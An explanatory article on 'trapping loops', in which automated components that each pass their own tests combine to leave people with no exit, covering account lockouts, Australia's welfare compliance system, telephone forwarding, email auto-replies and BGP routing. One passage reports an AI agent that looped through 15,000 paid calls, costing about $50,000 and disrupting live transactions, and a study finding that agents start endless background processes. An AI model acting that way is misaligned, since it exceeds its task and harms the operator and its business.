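# Trapping loops: how automated components that each work can leave people with no way out

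## What is a trapping loop?

A trapping loop is a fault that can arise in any service built from several automated parts. Each part does its own job acceptably, but together they keep passing a person back and forth without ever deciding the request. The idea draws on computer science, where researchers have long studied programs that get stuck, and on the study of bureaucracy. It is relevant to AI safety because language models now do the work of many such parts.

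### An invented example

Take a company with a hundred million customer accounts. The company and all its numbers are invented, for illustration only.

A fraud classifier, a program that scores each login for signs of theft, locks any account with a high score. In one month it locks 100,000 people out of accounts they own, some because they were travelling and others because they had bought a new laptop. An identity check then sends a six-digit code to the phone number on file and restores the account to whoever enters it. 98,000 of the owners still have that phone and get back in within minutes.

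The other 2,000 customers have changed their phone numbers, and phone companies have since given the old numbers to strangers, who now receive the codes. So these customers try the company's chatbot. For someone with a locked account, it can only link to the identity check or, if the customer replies that the check is no use, open a ticket, which is a numbered record of the problem for the support staff. The ticketing system then sends an automatic request for confirmation. The reply has to come from a verified account, because otherwise a thief could persuade the staff to hand over someone else's account. A final rule closes any ticket that gets no such reply within 14 days.

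These customers do not have a verified account. On the fourteenth day, the ticket closes and the customer receives an automatic message asking them to try logging in again, but the account is still locked.

The whole arrangement fits in a small diagram of states (the situations a customer can be in) and transitions (the steps from one to another):

- **Locked out** leads to the identity check or to the chatbot.
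- **Identity check** leads to "back in" with the right code, and otherwise to "locked out".
- **Chatbot** leads to the identity check or to an open ticket.
- **Open ticket** leads to a staff decision if a reply comes from a verified account, and otherwise, after 14 days, to "locked out".
- **Back in** and **staff decision** are the two ways for the matter to end.

A customer without the phone starts at "locked out". From there, the arrows lead to the identity check and the chatbot in one step, and to the open ticket in two. A third step adds nothing, because the ticket leads only back to the start. This customer can therefore reach only four states, and neither ending is among them. A computer can follow every arrow in the same way on a much larger diagram. For a customer who has the phone, the only difference is that the arrow from the identity check to "back in" works, so that customer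 can get back in.

### Every part passes its own test

Each of the four automated parts is a *component*, which means it has its own task and its own test of success. The *pipeline* is everything that a single request passes through. Here it consists of the four components, the rules that join them, the support staff, and the phone company that reassigned the old number, even though that company is a separate organisation and unaware of the problem.

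The team behind the fraud classifier checks that it locks most stolen accounts and few others. It passes, with 100,000 mistaken locks among 100 million accounts, or one in a thousand. The identity check readmits 98% of owners and no known thieves. Testers who read the chatbot's transcripts find that it always gave the correct link and opened a ticket whenever a customer needed one. The manager of the ticket queue looks for abandoned cases and finds no case more than 14 days old.

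The trapped customers even improve some of these figures. Someone who keeps trying will open about two tickets a month, and both will close on time. Two thousand such people add about 4,000 on-time closures a month, and thousands of chatbot conversations in which every answer was right.

A component is *locally reasonable* if it meets its own specification and a reviewer who examined it alone would accept it. The ticket rule meets this standard even though it harms customers who cannot verify themselves, because the defect is in how the rule combines with the verification system. To see the problem, the rule's author would have to know that a code sent to an old phone number is the only way to get verified. If the company also had a counter where a clerk checked passports, the same rule would do no harm.

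*Isolated loops* (Mosko, 2021) describes how this happens to files and manufactured goods. A visa application moves from station to station, and a clear and consistent rule at each one determines where it goes next. Together, the rules can still send an application back to a station it has already visited, and in a large system nobody may understand the overall effect. Mosko's method counts these returns for each case without treating them as bad in themselves, because an application with missing pages may simply go back into the queue once the applicant has supplied them. Similarly, an owner of one of the locked accounts who mistypes the code goes round the loop once and then gets in. Many sound processes contain loops, which trap people only when no way out remains.

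A single component can also pass a test and still fail to finish a task. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) tested whether a model could pick the right software tool for a request from two to four candidates, with the option of using none. The model chose correctly in all 200 cases, but the test did not involve running the tools. On interactive tasks, where one step leads to the next, the same model fell into repetition, which the paper counts from the third time the model takes the same action in the same state.

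### Exit, deadlock, livelock and trap

An *exit* is a state in which the person's request is resolved, or finally refused by someone with authority to decide it. A final refusal counts as an exit because the person can then stop waiting and take the matter elsewhere.

British rules for financial firms spell out what this looks like. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *DISP 1.6 Complaints time limit rules*, a firm normally has eight weeks to send a "final response". The response may accept the complaint, offer redress without accepting it, or reject it with reasons, and it must tell the customer that they can now take the case to the independent Financial Ombudsman Service. A firm that has no answer after eight weeks must explain why and still point the customer to the ombudsman. For complaints about payment services, the limit is 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional circumstances.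 The British government's guidance for its own departments, *Designing good government services*, has a similar principle under the heading "There are no dead ends": every user should reach a clear outcome, even if they turn out to be ineligible.

By this standard, the closed ticket is not an exit, because nobody with authority has considered the case. It may still look just like a refusal on a manager's screen.

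The example also shows both classic ways a computer system can get stuck. While the ticket is open, the company is waiting for a reply from a verified account, and the customer is waiting for the company to restore the account so that they can reply. This is a *deadlock*, a state in which nothing further can happen because each party is waiting for another. A time limit is a common remedy for deadlock, but here it closes the ticket on day 14 and the customer starts again. Over several months, the repeated process is a *livelock*, activity that continues without progress towards an exit. Edward Ashcroft coined that word in 1975, in a paper about airline booking systems.

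British telecoms companies use the word "deadlock" in nearly the opposite sense, because a "deadlock letter" gives the customer a way out. The letter is a provider's written statement that it cannot resolve a dispute. The Communications Ombudsman's *Consumer wait time reduced* (2026) explains that a customer who has one can bring the case to the ombudsman without the usual wait.

A *trapping loop*, finally, is a set of states that a person can enter and from which no action open to them leads to an exit. The phrase "open to them" carries much of the weight, and the mathematics of games helps to make it exact. Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, studies games in which a token moves around a diagram of states. In some states a player named Eve chooses the next move, in others a player named Adam does, and in the rest chance decides. A set of states U is a trap for Eve if it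 meets two conditions:

- from every state in U where Eve or chance moves, all the arrows lead to states in U;
- from every state in U where Adam moves, at least one arrow leads to a state in U.

Eve can then never leave unless Adam lets her. The customer's position closely resembles Eve's, and the company's resembles Adam's. A manager could probably unlock any of the 2,000 accounts by hand, and might occasionally do so after an angry letter, but the customers are still trapped because only the company can make that move. The two cases differ in two ways. Adam is an opponent who chooses to keep Eve in, whereas the company has only rules, fixed in advance, that happen to have this effect. Horn's games also never stop, so they have no counterpart to a plain deadlock, which traps a person just as much.

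### Delays, refusals and runaway programs

Customers who get slow service still have a way out. The telecoms regulator Ofcom (2025) found that the biggest British providers had resolved 79% of complaints in less than a week and 94% within six weeks. Roughly 700,000 customers still had open complaints at six weeks, and only about 19% of them got a solution or a referral to an independent scheme before the eighth week. The rest waited longer, but not indefinitely, because at eight weeks the provider had to tell them about the independent scheme. Ofcom considered these waits bad enough to change the rule, and since April 2026 the limit has been six weeks.

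On day ten, a customer can't tell a slow queue from a trap, but tracking a whole group over time shows the difference. The number of people still waiting falls towards zero in a slow service, but levels off in a trap. Of the 100,000 owners in the example, 2,000 are still locked out after a day and after a year.

Chance can blur the distinction between a trapping loop and a delay. Suppose the company sent one ticket in fifty, picked at random, to an employee who would look at it whether or not a verified reply had come. A customer who kept opening tickets would eventually get out, but the average wait would be fifty tickets of 14 days each, or 700 days. Strictly speaking, that is a delay, though the difference might matter little to the customer.

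A justified final refusal is easier to distinguish from a trapping loop. If an employee reviews a ticket and concludes that the person asking is a thief, the request has reached an exit. The same is true if the employee wrongly turns away the real owner. That refusal is unjust, but the owner can challenge it before an ombudsman or a court, while the 2,000 have no decision to challenge.

Some endless loops don't trap anyone. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts a case he traces to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. A financial company had set an AI agent (a language model that works in repeated steps, calling software tools as it goes) to reconcile its accounts. The agent found a corrupted entry, the tool for handling it failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. In under an hour it made more than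 15,000 paid calls to other software, at a cost of about $50,000, and disrupted live business transactions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents readily start background processes with no condition for stopping, even after harmless requests. The operator pays for loops like these, and the bill is hard to miss. But the loop in the locked-account example costs the company almost nothing, and the people it harms are outside the company.

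### Why averages hide a trap

None of the 2,000 locked-out customers still has the phone. Customers with the phone always get back in and customers without it never do, so the overall success rate is 0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%. Trying again won't help the customers without the phone, but a manager who sees only the 98% will naturally read it as a small risk that everyone shares, and may conclude that they just need to try again. If the same thing happens every month, the success rate will stay at 98% while the number of people locked out reaches 24,000 by the end of the year.

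Real complaints follow this pattern. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, quotes a person who received a collection notice for a debt they did not owe. The phone menu asked for account details, and the online chat kept redirecting them to the login page. "I don't have an account, how can I login?" they wrote. Both routes might have worked for a customer with an account. Other attributes only make a loop more likely. According to PBS's *Customer service chatbots used by banks raises concerns for consumer watchdog*, the bureau also found that older customers and those whose primary language is not English may end up in a loop, unable to reach a human agent.

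Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, measured something similar in models that decide who gets a loan. For each applicant they worked out the *reachable set*, which is every version of the application the person could bring about by their own actions, and then checked whether the model would approve any of them. Their simplest illustration has 150 people and records whether each has applied before and whether each is 60 or over. Both facts can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 people for whom both are true. None of them can change either fact, so the model will always refuse them, including the 15 who would have repaid.

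On a real credit dataset of 5,842 people, one model left 22.3% of the people it refused with no way to change the result. Another model left 31.3% of the people it refused with no way to do so, but the two were about equally accurate, so a lender comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the first.

A refusal of this kind is still an exit if the lender means it to be final, but it becomes a trap when the lender invites people to improve their application and reapply. Kothari and colleagues also tested DiCE, a program that suggests changes to reverse a refusal. For 42.1% of the people the first model turned down, it recommended something impossible. An applicant who relied on that advice could keep reapplying and being refused for years.

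Their results also depend heavily on which actions count as open. They considered only limits that apply to everybody, such as the fact that nobody gets younger. Individuals face further limits, so Kothari and colleagues recommend using such an audit to flag a harmful model, but never to certify a model as safe. For example, checking passports at a counter would free most of the 2,000 owners, but not the one who is too ill to travel.

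Sometimes, though, a model ought to give an answer that the person cannot change. The same researchers give the example of content moderation, where people can trick a model if they can sway it. The identity check is also meant to resist trickery, so the company wants a thief to go round in circles. This makes the 2,000 owners hard to find as well as hard to help. The company's records have no field for "no longer has this phone", so an owner who is stuck looks the same in them as a thief the system has stopped, with a code sent and no correct code typed in.

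## Where have people been caught in one?

Most of what we know about real trapping loops comes from the people caught in them. They can report which messages they got and in what order, but they never see the rules behind the messages, so part of each account is inference. The best evidence comes from a welfare system in Australia, where official investigators could also examine the rules.

### Help that requires the locked account

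Late in 2025 Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian author of programming books, tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card from a large chain store. As Buttfield-Addison (2025) tells it on his website, the code failed, and the shop thought the card had probably been compromised and agreed to replace it. Shortly afterwards Apple closed the account he had held for about 25 years. His phone and computers stopped syncing, and he lost access to thousands of dollars' worth of software and media.

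He suspected an automated fraud check, which is a reasonable inference, though Apple did not confirm it. *Compromised Apple Gift Card Saga Ends Well, but Risks Remain* (2025), from the Apple newsletter TidBITS, explains that Apple's automated systems check for card numbers that someone has already redeemed, and his card appears to have been one of those. Some former Apple support advisers thought there was probably more to the case than one failed card. The check is easy to defend, since a thief who has copied a code has to redeem it somewhere, but the honest buyer of a tampered card also tries to redeem that code.

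Apple's support staff would not tell him why the account was closed. When he asked to be transferred to someone with wider authority, they replied that it "won't lead to a different outcome". This is also defensible, because if any support worker could reopen an account closed for fraud, fraudsters would keep phoning support. Most of the other help Apple suggested, including its system for sending documents securely, required him to sign in to an Apple service, which he could not do. He did manage to send Apple the receipt for the card, but he remained stuck because nobody he could reach had the power to act on it.

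A senior adviser suggested that Buttfield-Addison open a new account. Buttfield-Addison was only guessing at how Apple's systems work, but he feared they would recognise his devices, link the new account to the closed one and disable it too.

He got out of the loop by publishing his story. Several technology sites covered it. Apple's Executive Relations office contacted him on 14 December and restored the account on 18 December. He had also written to Australian regulators and ombudsmen, but they take months just to assign a case.

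This seems to have been a trapping loop rather than a final refusal. A final refusal by someone with authority would have been an exit, and Apple's staff presented the closure as permanent. But another office reversed it within days, which suggests that nobody with authority had considered the case before. A reader's comment under TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) supports this reading. About two years earlier, Apple had closed that reader's account, and a representative had told him that there was no way to reinstate it. The representative later offered to ask someone higher up, and the account worked again a couple of days after that, without any press coverage. Apple evidently had a way to reopen such accounts, but customers could not use it directly and might never learn that it existed.

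The social network X put many more people in a similar position in November 2025, though most of them probably not for long. X wanted to retire its twitter.com address, so it needed users who logged in with a security key (a small physical device, such as a YubiKey) or a passkey (a credential stored on a phone or computer) to register it again under x.com. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company's warning that after 10 November it would lock the accounts of users who had not done so. They could unlock their accounts by registering again, choosing another second step for logging in, or giving up the second step.

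A locked-out user nominally had three exits, but some users who re-enrolled got the same demand again. Windows Central's *X goes down hard with a security ‘YubiKey’ error* quotes one who had registered a key through a phone and still could not get past the message. Another had a passkey that worked by fingerprint, but the page would accept only a physical key. This user had to log in to remove the old passkey, but could not log in without getting past the page. Having to log in presumably blocked the other two exits as well, because people normally change or switch off a second step in their account settings. A third user reported that X had then flagged the account for suspicious login activity. If the repeated attempts caused that flag, a second component was reacting to the failure of the first.

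X's decisions to move the keys and set a deadline were reasonable, but the re-enrolment step was not *locally reasonable*, because it failed at its own task. This was partly an ordinary bug. It became a trap because the lock depended on the broken step and users had no way round it, so only X could let them out. Unnamed sources told Windows Central that engineers were reversing the change, and its reporter got back in about an hour and a half after the trouble began. Three days after the deadline, other people were still reporting login problems, according to TechRadar's *Unsurprisingly, X users locked out in the cold after botched authentication switch*. X had made no official comment by then, so the exact fault is unknown.

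### Rejections without a reason

Loops can also occur without a locked account. Kaplan, a Stanford scholar writing for the news site Lookout, describes trying to collect a small fee for advising a public university. The company handling the payment needed a W-9, the form Americans use to give their tax details to whoever is paying them. It rejected his first form because he had signed it the previous year, which is a plausible rule because tax details go out of date. He sent a newly signed form and received an automated reply acknowledging it and saying that someone would get back to him.

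Over the next two weeks he resubmitted the form repeatedly and got the same automated rejection each time, now without a reason. The website listed no telephone number, and every inquiry he sent got the same automated rejection as the form. He does not report finding a way out.

Kaplan does not name the company, and he could see only its messages. The system may still have been judging the old form, or the new one may have had a different fault, which he could have corrected in a minute if the message had named it. His belief that no human looked at the form is also an inference from the replies.

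He had better luck with a washer and dryer from the retailer Costco, although it cost him nearly $700. Costco cancelled the order because his account had the name Robert and the order had the name Bob. He learned this only when he reached an employee, after almost an hour with a chatbot. He ordered again, and Costco cancelled again because the delivery address, a property he rents out, did not match his home address. Costco cancelled several more orders for similar reasons before an employee helped him place one that went through, and by then the sale was over.

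Any shop might want to check a name and an address before sending out expensive goods. These checks delayed Kaplan because each cancellation revealed at most one problem, and the next order could then fail on another. The loop did have an exit, because there were only so many details to get wrong and an employee could step in.

The CFPB's study of bank chatbots includes an October 2022 complaint about a customer who was refinancing a mortgage. The mortgage company could not obtain the customer's credit report because it was apparently frozen. People freeze their reports to stop thieves from borrowing in their name. But according to both the customer's online account and the automated telephone line, the report was not frozen. The customer and the mortgage company both tried for two weeks to reach an employee, and neither succeeded.

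The telephone line may well have been reading its record correctly. If so, its answer was useless because the mortgage company was getting a different answer from somewhere else, and only a person could have compared the two. This is an inference, because the complaint establishes only that the answers contradicted each other, that calls failed for two weeks, and that the customer was still waiting at the time of writing.

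### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Since July 2018, Australia has used a system called the Targeted Compliance Framework to check that unemployed people on income support look for work. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) has overall responsibility for it. Services Australia, which handles the payments, decides on penalties. Organisations contracted by DEWR, called "providers", help people find jobs and report them when they miss a requirement.

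The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out how the parts fit together. Until DEWR began to suspend parts of the system in July 2024, it worked roughly as follows:

- The provider approves a job plan, with tasks such as interviews and job applications. If it decides that someone has missed a task without a valid reason, it records a demerit.
- After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the plan. Someone who is not capable returns to the "Green Zone" with no demerits. Someone who is capable enters the "Penalty Zone".
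- In the Penalty Zone, a missed task suspends the payment immediately. Services Australia then investigates whether the person had a reasonable excuse. A third failure without one means that the payment is cancelled for at least four weeks, after which the person has to apply again.

Most people could end a suspension easily. According to the Department of Social Services, a suspension generally ends once the person contacts the provider and resumes the activity or attends an appointment, and back-pay normally follows. Ending a suspension was harder when the problem lay with the provider.

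A job seeker whose provider had wrongly recorded a missed appointment might phone Services Australia about the suspended payment, but its staff are instructed to refer such callers to their provider. If the job seeker complained about the provider instead, the agency replied with a standard letter saying that it could not help and suggesting they contact the relevant organisation. DEWR did accept complaints about providers, but until it reformed the process in October 2024, by default it sent people back to the provider to resolve them.

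Each referral makes sense on its own. The provider has the appointment records and can lift the suspension, so a call centre is usually right to send people there. But for someone whose dispute was with the provider, all of these routes led back to it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman documents the referrals but does not trace any one person's path through them or call them a loop. Calling them a loop is an inference from how the rules combine.

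Job seekers also had a legal way out at some steps. They could challenge a cancellation before an independent tribunal, but they could not appeal against the capability assessment, and the ombudsman describes the five demerits that lead to that assessment as non-reviewable. The right of review was also easy to miss. The cancellation letter mentioned it in small print at the end, and in one of the four recorded investigations that the ombudsman's staff examined, the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review.

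Many people apparently had something worth disputing. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them, or about 4,900, after talking to the job seeker. The payments had already stopped by then, because suspension in that zone was immediate. The most common reasons for overturning a failure were medical conditions and confusion about the requirement, at 21% each.

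A second loop involved the job plan. From July to September 2024, Services Australia carried out 3,820 capability assessments of people with providers and found that 51% of these people could not meet the requirements in their plans. Their demerits went back to zero, but that helps only if the plan changes too. Providers also conduct capability interviews, and DEWR found that 54% of those it reviewed in early 2024 had not followed the correct procedure for updating requirements that people could not meet. Someone who returned to the Green Zone with the same impossible plan could collect five more demerits and go through the process again. The reports do not show how often that happened.

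The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system for DEWR, and Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) lists three computer faults that together harmed 1,326 people. Deloitte considers the word "defect" imprecise because the problems came mostly from how the designers had translated policy into program rules. Two of the faults had been there since the start and went unnoticed for more than five years, while the software worked as designed. The third was closer to an ordinary bug, which technicians introduced while repairing one of the others.

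One of the faults is a clear case of parts that did not fit together. The system moved 88 people on towards penalties even though they had got their fifth demerit removed.

Deloitte also calculated that the system handled more than 640,000 cases a month, over 99.9% of them without an identified error. It cites an error rate of 5% to 6.5% for people processing data by hand. But the system's figure leaves out errors nobody noticed, and the two original faults went unnoticed for a long time. A demerit that follows the rules, for missing a task the person could never have done, would presumably also count as correct processing.

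The most serious failure was at the final step. From April 2022, the law required an official to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment for repeated failures. Deloitte found no documented evidence that anyone had done so, and the ombudsman concluded that 985 cancellations, affecting 964 people, were unlawful. These people had received what looked like a final decision, but no one with authority had made it, so the cancellation, like the closed ticket in the invented example, gave them no way out.

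DEWR's secretary stopped these cancellations in July 2024, but the department did not start contacting the people affected until June 2025. By December 2025 it had repaid 604 of them a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each. Anyone who had lost more, for instance by borrowing money to cover the gap, had to make a separate claim. The ombudsman thought it unfair to ask people for records of events up to three years old when the government had made the mistake.

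The repair is still not finished. According to Shepparton News, the department's secretary, Simon Duggan, told a Senate committee that returning the system to lawful operation would take a long time. DEWR published an update on restarting parts of it on 19 October 2026. Penalties such as cancellation are paused, but DEWR warns job seekers that it may still suspend their payments, so the newspaper's description of the system as paused is only partly correct.

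### How common are such loops?

Nobody has a reliable count. The closest figure is in the research firm Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Dismantle Service “Doom Loops”* (2024), an interview with its analyst Christopher Sladdin. "Doom loop" is the customer-service industry's name for redirecting customers endlessly without resolving their problem. Sladdin distinguishes loops inside a telephone menu, loops inside a chatbot, and "multichannel" loops, in which a company passes the customer between channels, such as from the chatbot to the phone line to email.

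According to Gartner, 30% of customers go through at least three channels, and they often return to one they have already tried. Sladdin considers multichannel loops more common than the other two kinds. He gives no percentage for telephone menus and chatbots, and says only that the share of people affected is low but their number is large. The 30% counts channels used rather than people trapped, so it includes a customer who tried the website and the chatbot and then had the problem solved by phone. Sladdin points out that many customers who eventually got a resolution still feel they were in a loop.

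According to a story on the TidBITS forum, a reader bought a $100 Apple gift card at the American chain Target and found that someone had already used it. Target's staff sent him to Apple. Apple confirmed that the card had been used before he bought it and sent him back to Target, where only the manager could give a refund. For privacy reasons, the staff would not tell him when the manager worked, so he had to keep coming back until he found the manager there. This might count as a loop by Gartner's measure, but he was not trapped, and most of the runaround came from people following rules.

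The CFPB's 2023 study covers a larger group of users but doesn't count how many were caught in a loop. It found that more than 98 million people, about 37% of the American population, had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. The bureau reported that "several" customers had complained of doom loops, which is consistent with loops catching one user in a thousand (about 98,000 people) or one in a hundred thousand (fewer than 1,000). The bureau also cited a survey in which 78% of people who had dealt with a chatbot needed a human afterwards because the chatbot had failed them. Estimating how many were trapped would require knowing how many of them then reached a human.

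These findings are also dated, because they describe banks that mostly used simple chatbots with fixed menus or keywords. More recent numbers tend to measure something else. Kaplan cites a survey in which 82% of consumers preferred dealing with a human, but that doesn't measure how often machines trap people. TidBITS searched Apple's support forum for "gift card disabled" and got over a thousand discussions. Some will concern the same problem, others may have nothing to do with a locked account, and most people with a locked account probably never post. Windows Central guessed that the X failure affected thousands of accounts, "if not millions".

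Between July 2022 and July 2024, Australians made 11,652 complaints about their employment services, 94% of them about providers. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman asked what had happened to the complaints about providers, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) could not say, because its computer system did not hold the outcomes in a usable form. It also could not say how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged. DEWR began recording outcomes in March 2025.

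The number of people harmed also depends heavily on which step one counts. The 985 unlawful cancellations involved repeated failures in the Penalty Zone. DEWR has also stopped cancelling payments for people who did not reconnect with their provider within four weeks of a suspension. When discussing these cancellations, the ombudsman cites an analysis reported in *The Guardian*, which found that more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. The four-week limit works much like the rule in the invented example that closed unanswered tickets after 14 days. But even from the larger figure, we can't tell how many people had tried to reconnect and failed, and how many had simply found a job and stopped replying.

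The published cases are also a skewed sample. Buttfield-Addison had written more than 20 books and had friends inside Apple, Kaplan could get an article published, and the X failure locked out technology journalists. People with an audience are more likely to have their cases reported and, as the Apple case suggests, to get out, so the published cases are a poor guide to how long an ordinary person stays stuck.

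Official complaint statistics avoid some of this bias. Ofcom's figures for British telecoms, for example, record how many complaints are still open after six weeks, regardless of who made them. But the figures exclude anyone who never manages to lodge a complaint, which is a likely result of getting stuck in a phone menu or a chatbot.

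## Did automated systems form such loops before AI?

Australia's benefit system sent people around in loops by following fixed rules, without AI. Engineers had seen the same fault decades earlier in telephone exchanges, email and internet routing. Those cases are easier to study than the ones involving customers and job seekers because the engineers wrote down the rules behind each loop and the remedies they tried.

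### Telephone features that undo each other

In the 1960s telephone companies began to run their exchanges by computer, which let them sell extra services, such as forwarding calls or blocking certain callers. Engineers call these services features, and a *feature interaction* occurs when one feature changes the effect of another. Some interactions are useful, but *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) reports that they became notorious for causing bugs and delays, and that developers had no effective way to manage them. One reason, according to *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (Turner and Magill, 2013), is that different people may design and test each feature. For example, "forward on busy" sends a second call elsewhere, while "call waiting" keeps it on the line. Each works alone, but if a subscriber has both, only one can handle a given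 call.

Two colleagues can create the simplest loop by forwarding their phones to each other. Ann plans to spend the day at Ben's desk, so she forwards her calls to his number. Ben, who doesn't know this, plans to work at Ann's desk and forwards his calls to hers. Both instructions are sensible, but a call to either number now reaches neither phone. *Stop creating a loop with \*72* (douglas.ross, 2012), a forum post about an office phone system, describes clients who kept forwarding their extensions to each other. The poster found nothing that would stop them, so he wrote a script that checks each new instruction and rejects any that would complete a loop.

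A loop can also form around a single subscriber. In one of Zave's examples, Alice signs up for a service that looks up her location and forwards her calls there, and her office number forwards every call to the service. This works until Alice is in her office. The service then sends the call to her office number, which sends it back to the service.

Call blocking and call forwarding can defeat each other. Suppose Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature in Zave's example replaces Alice's number with Bob's, because Bob is considered responsible for this part of the call, so Carol's phone rings despite the block. If the feature kept Alice's number, Carol's block would stop a call that Bob had asked the exchange to send to her. Replacing the number can also create a loop. If Carol misses the call and presses the button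 to return it, the exchange rings Bob's number, which forwards the call back to Carol.

Zave also describes a livelock that involves no forwarding. Alice and Bob are both on the phone to other people, and each asks a feature to connect the two of them as soon as both lines are free. When the lines free up, both features try to ring both phones at once, and both fail. They wait the same short time, while the phones sit idle, then try again with the same result. A random wait before each attempt would let one feature go first.

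Exchanges can't simply ban chains of forwarding, because some chains are right and the settings don't show which ones. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is working at Carol's desk, Alice's calls should go on to Carol's phone. But the settings would be the same if Bob were on holiday and Alice had borrowed his office, and then her calls should stop at Bob's phone.

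The usual remedies are therefore partial. If two features on one line conflict, the exchange can rank them and apply only the higher one. For long chains, it can limit the number of times a call is forwarded. Avaya's *Interactions for Chained Call Forwarding* describes an office system with such a limit. If a call reaches the limit at a phone that is busy or out of service, and the company has set no other destination, the call ends with a busy tone that doesn't tell the caller about the loop.

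Ranking the features works best when one company runs them all. Lennox and Schulzrinne, in *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, warned that internet calls would make ranking harder because separate organisations can each run some of the features on a call. These organisations may not know about each other, and competitors have little reason to cooperate.

### Automatic replies to email

Someone going on holiday can set their email to answer every message with a note that they are away. Suppose Dana writes to Eli just before leaving, and Eli is already away. Eli's program answers Dana, Dana's program answers that reply, and the two can go on exchanging notes until somebody notices or a mailbox fills up, even though each program is doing what its owner asked.

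The loop gets worse if each message sets off more than one reply. Programmers call this "sorcerer's apprentice mode". With two replies to every message, the tenth round alone has 1,024 messages.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), better known as RFC 3834, set out the standard remedies. It mainly recommends that every automatic reply carry a hidden line, "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", and that programs not answer messages marked this way. A program can also send its reply with an empty return address, to which other programs must never reply. An away program should also not send the same note to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the suggested default.

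This last rule works even if only one of the two programs follows it. Suppose Dana's program follows the standard, but Eli's doesn't mark its own replies or check for marks on others. Dana's program cannot recognise Eli's note as automatic, so it answers. Eli's program answers again, but Dana's has already sent its one note for the week, so the exchange stops. Marks alone would not have stopped it. Careless programs seem to have been common, judging by *RFC 3834*, in which the French engineer Bortzmeyer (2007) joked that an intern who had never read the standard must have written most of them.

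Forwarding causes a different kind of mail loop. If a university mailbox forwards everything to a work mailbox, and the work mailbox forwards everything back, one message can circulate without anyone writing a reply. Marking replies doesn't prevent this, so mail servers count how many times a message has been handled. Each server that handles a message adds a line to the top to record it. SMTP, the internet's mail standard, describes counting these lines as an effective way to detect a loop. It advises servers that use this method to set a high threshold, normally at least 100, because a low one would also reject legitimate messages that pass through many servers. When a server rejects a message, a failure notice normally goes back to the sender. The notice has an empty return address so that it can't start another loop.

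### Three networks that cannot settle

The internet consists of many thousands of separately managed networks, such as those of universities and internet providers. They find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network sends its neighbours the route it currently uses to reach a destination, and a neighbour can adopt that route by adding itself to the front. A network that receives several routes selects one according to its own policy, which may favour a longer route because it is cheaper or faster.

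*An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties* (Griffin and Wilfong, 1999) describes a small arrangement of networks, called BAD GADGET, in which these choices never settle. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) uses the same name for a version with four networks, but three are enough to show the problem.

Networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination, D, and a link to each of the other two. A's first choice is to reach D through B, using B's direct link. B's first choice is to go through C in the same way, and C's is to go through A. If that route is unavailable, each network uses its own direct link, which it prefers to any longer detour. Any one of these policies could make sense, for example because the neighbour has a faster link to D.

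Suppose that all three start with their direct links and then reconsider one at a time:

| Step | What happens | A's route | B's route | C's route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All three use their own links | direct | direct | direct |
| 1 | A learns that B goes direct, and switches to B | via B | direct | direct |
| 2 | B learns that C goes direct, and switches to C | via B | via C | direct |
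| 3 | B no longer goes direct, so A returns to its own link | direct | via C | direct |
| 4 | C learns that A goes direct, and switches to A | direct | via C | via A |
| 5 | C no longer goes direct, so B returns to its own link | direct | direct | via A |
| 6 | A learns that B goes direct, and switches to B | via B | direct | via A |
| 7 | A no longer goes direct, so C returns to its own link | via B | direct | direct |

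Step 7 leaves the networks exactly where they were after step 1, so the same six changes start again.

A different order of moves would not help. Each network has two choices, so there are eight combinations, and in every one at least one network has a reason to change. In the six that appear in steps 1 to 6, one network does. In the other two, the starting position and the one in which all three go through a neighbour, every network does.

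A network keeps its direct route only when its preferred neighbour is not going direct, and keeps its route through that neighbour only when the neighbour is. In a stable arrangement, "direct" and "via" would therefore have to alternate around the ring. This is impossible with three networks but possible with four, so adding one more network with the same kind of policy would fix the problem. That makes it hard to blame any single policy. Griffin and Wilfong call such policies "locally reasonable" and point out that nothing guarantees their combination will be reasonable.

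They also define a trap as a set of states that contains no settled state and has no arrow leading out. The locked-out customers were not trapped in this stricter sense, because the company could still have unlocked their accounts by hand. In BAD GADGET, no move leads to a settled state unless somebody changes a policy.

Loops that depend on timing are less serious. In a two-network example called DISAGREE, each network prefers to send its traffic through the other rather than directly. The example has two stable arrangements, in which one network sends directly and the other sends through it. The networks keep looping only if they always switch at the same moment, much as Alice's and Bob's phones did, and they settle as soon as one switches alone.

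A system can also work well for years and then turn into BAD GADGET. In a third example, SURPRISE, three networks normally reach a popular website through a fourth, which has an excellent connection. If one of the three loses its own link to the fourth, its backup plan is to go through one of the others. One of these plans is out of date because overworked administrators have not revised a rule they have never needed. When the link between the fourth network and the website breaks, all three switch to their backup plans at once. Each plan depends on the neighbour still having the good route, so the networks keep switching endlessly, as in BAD GADGET. The identity check in the invented example had a similar weakness, because it depended on the owner still having the phone.

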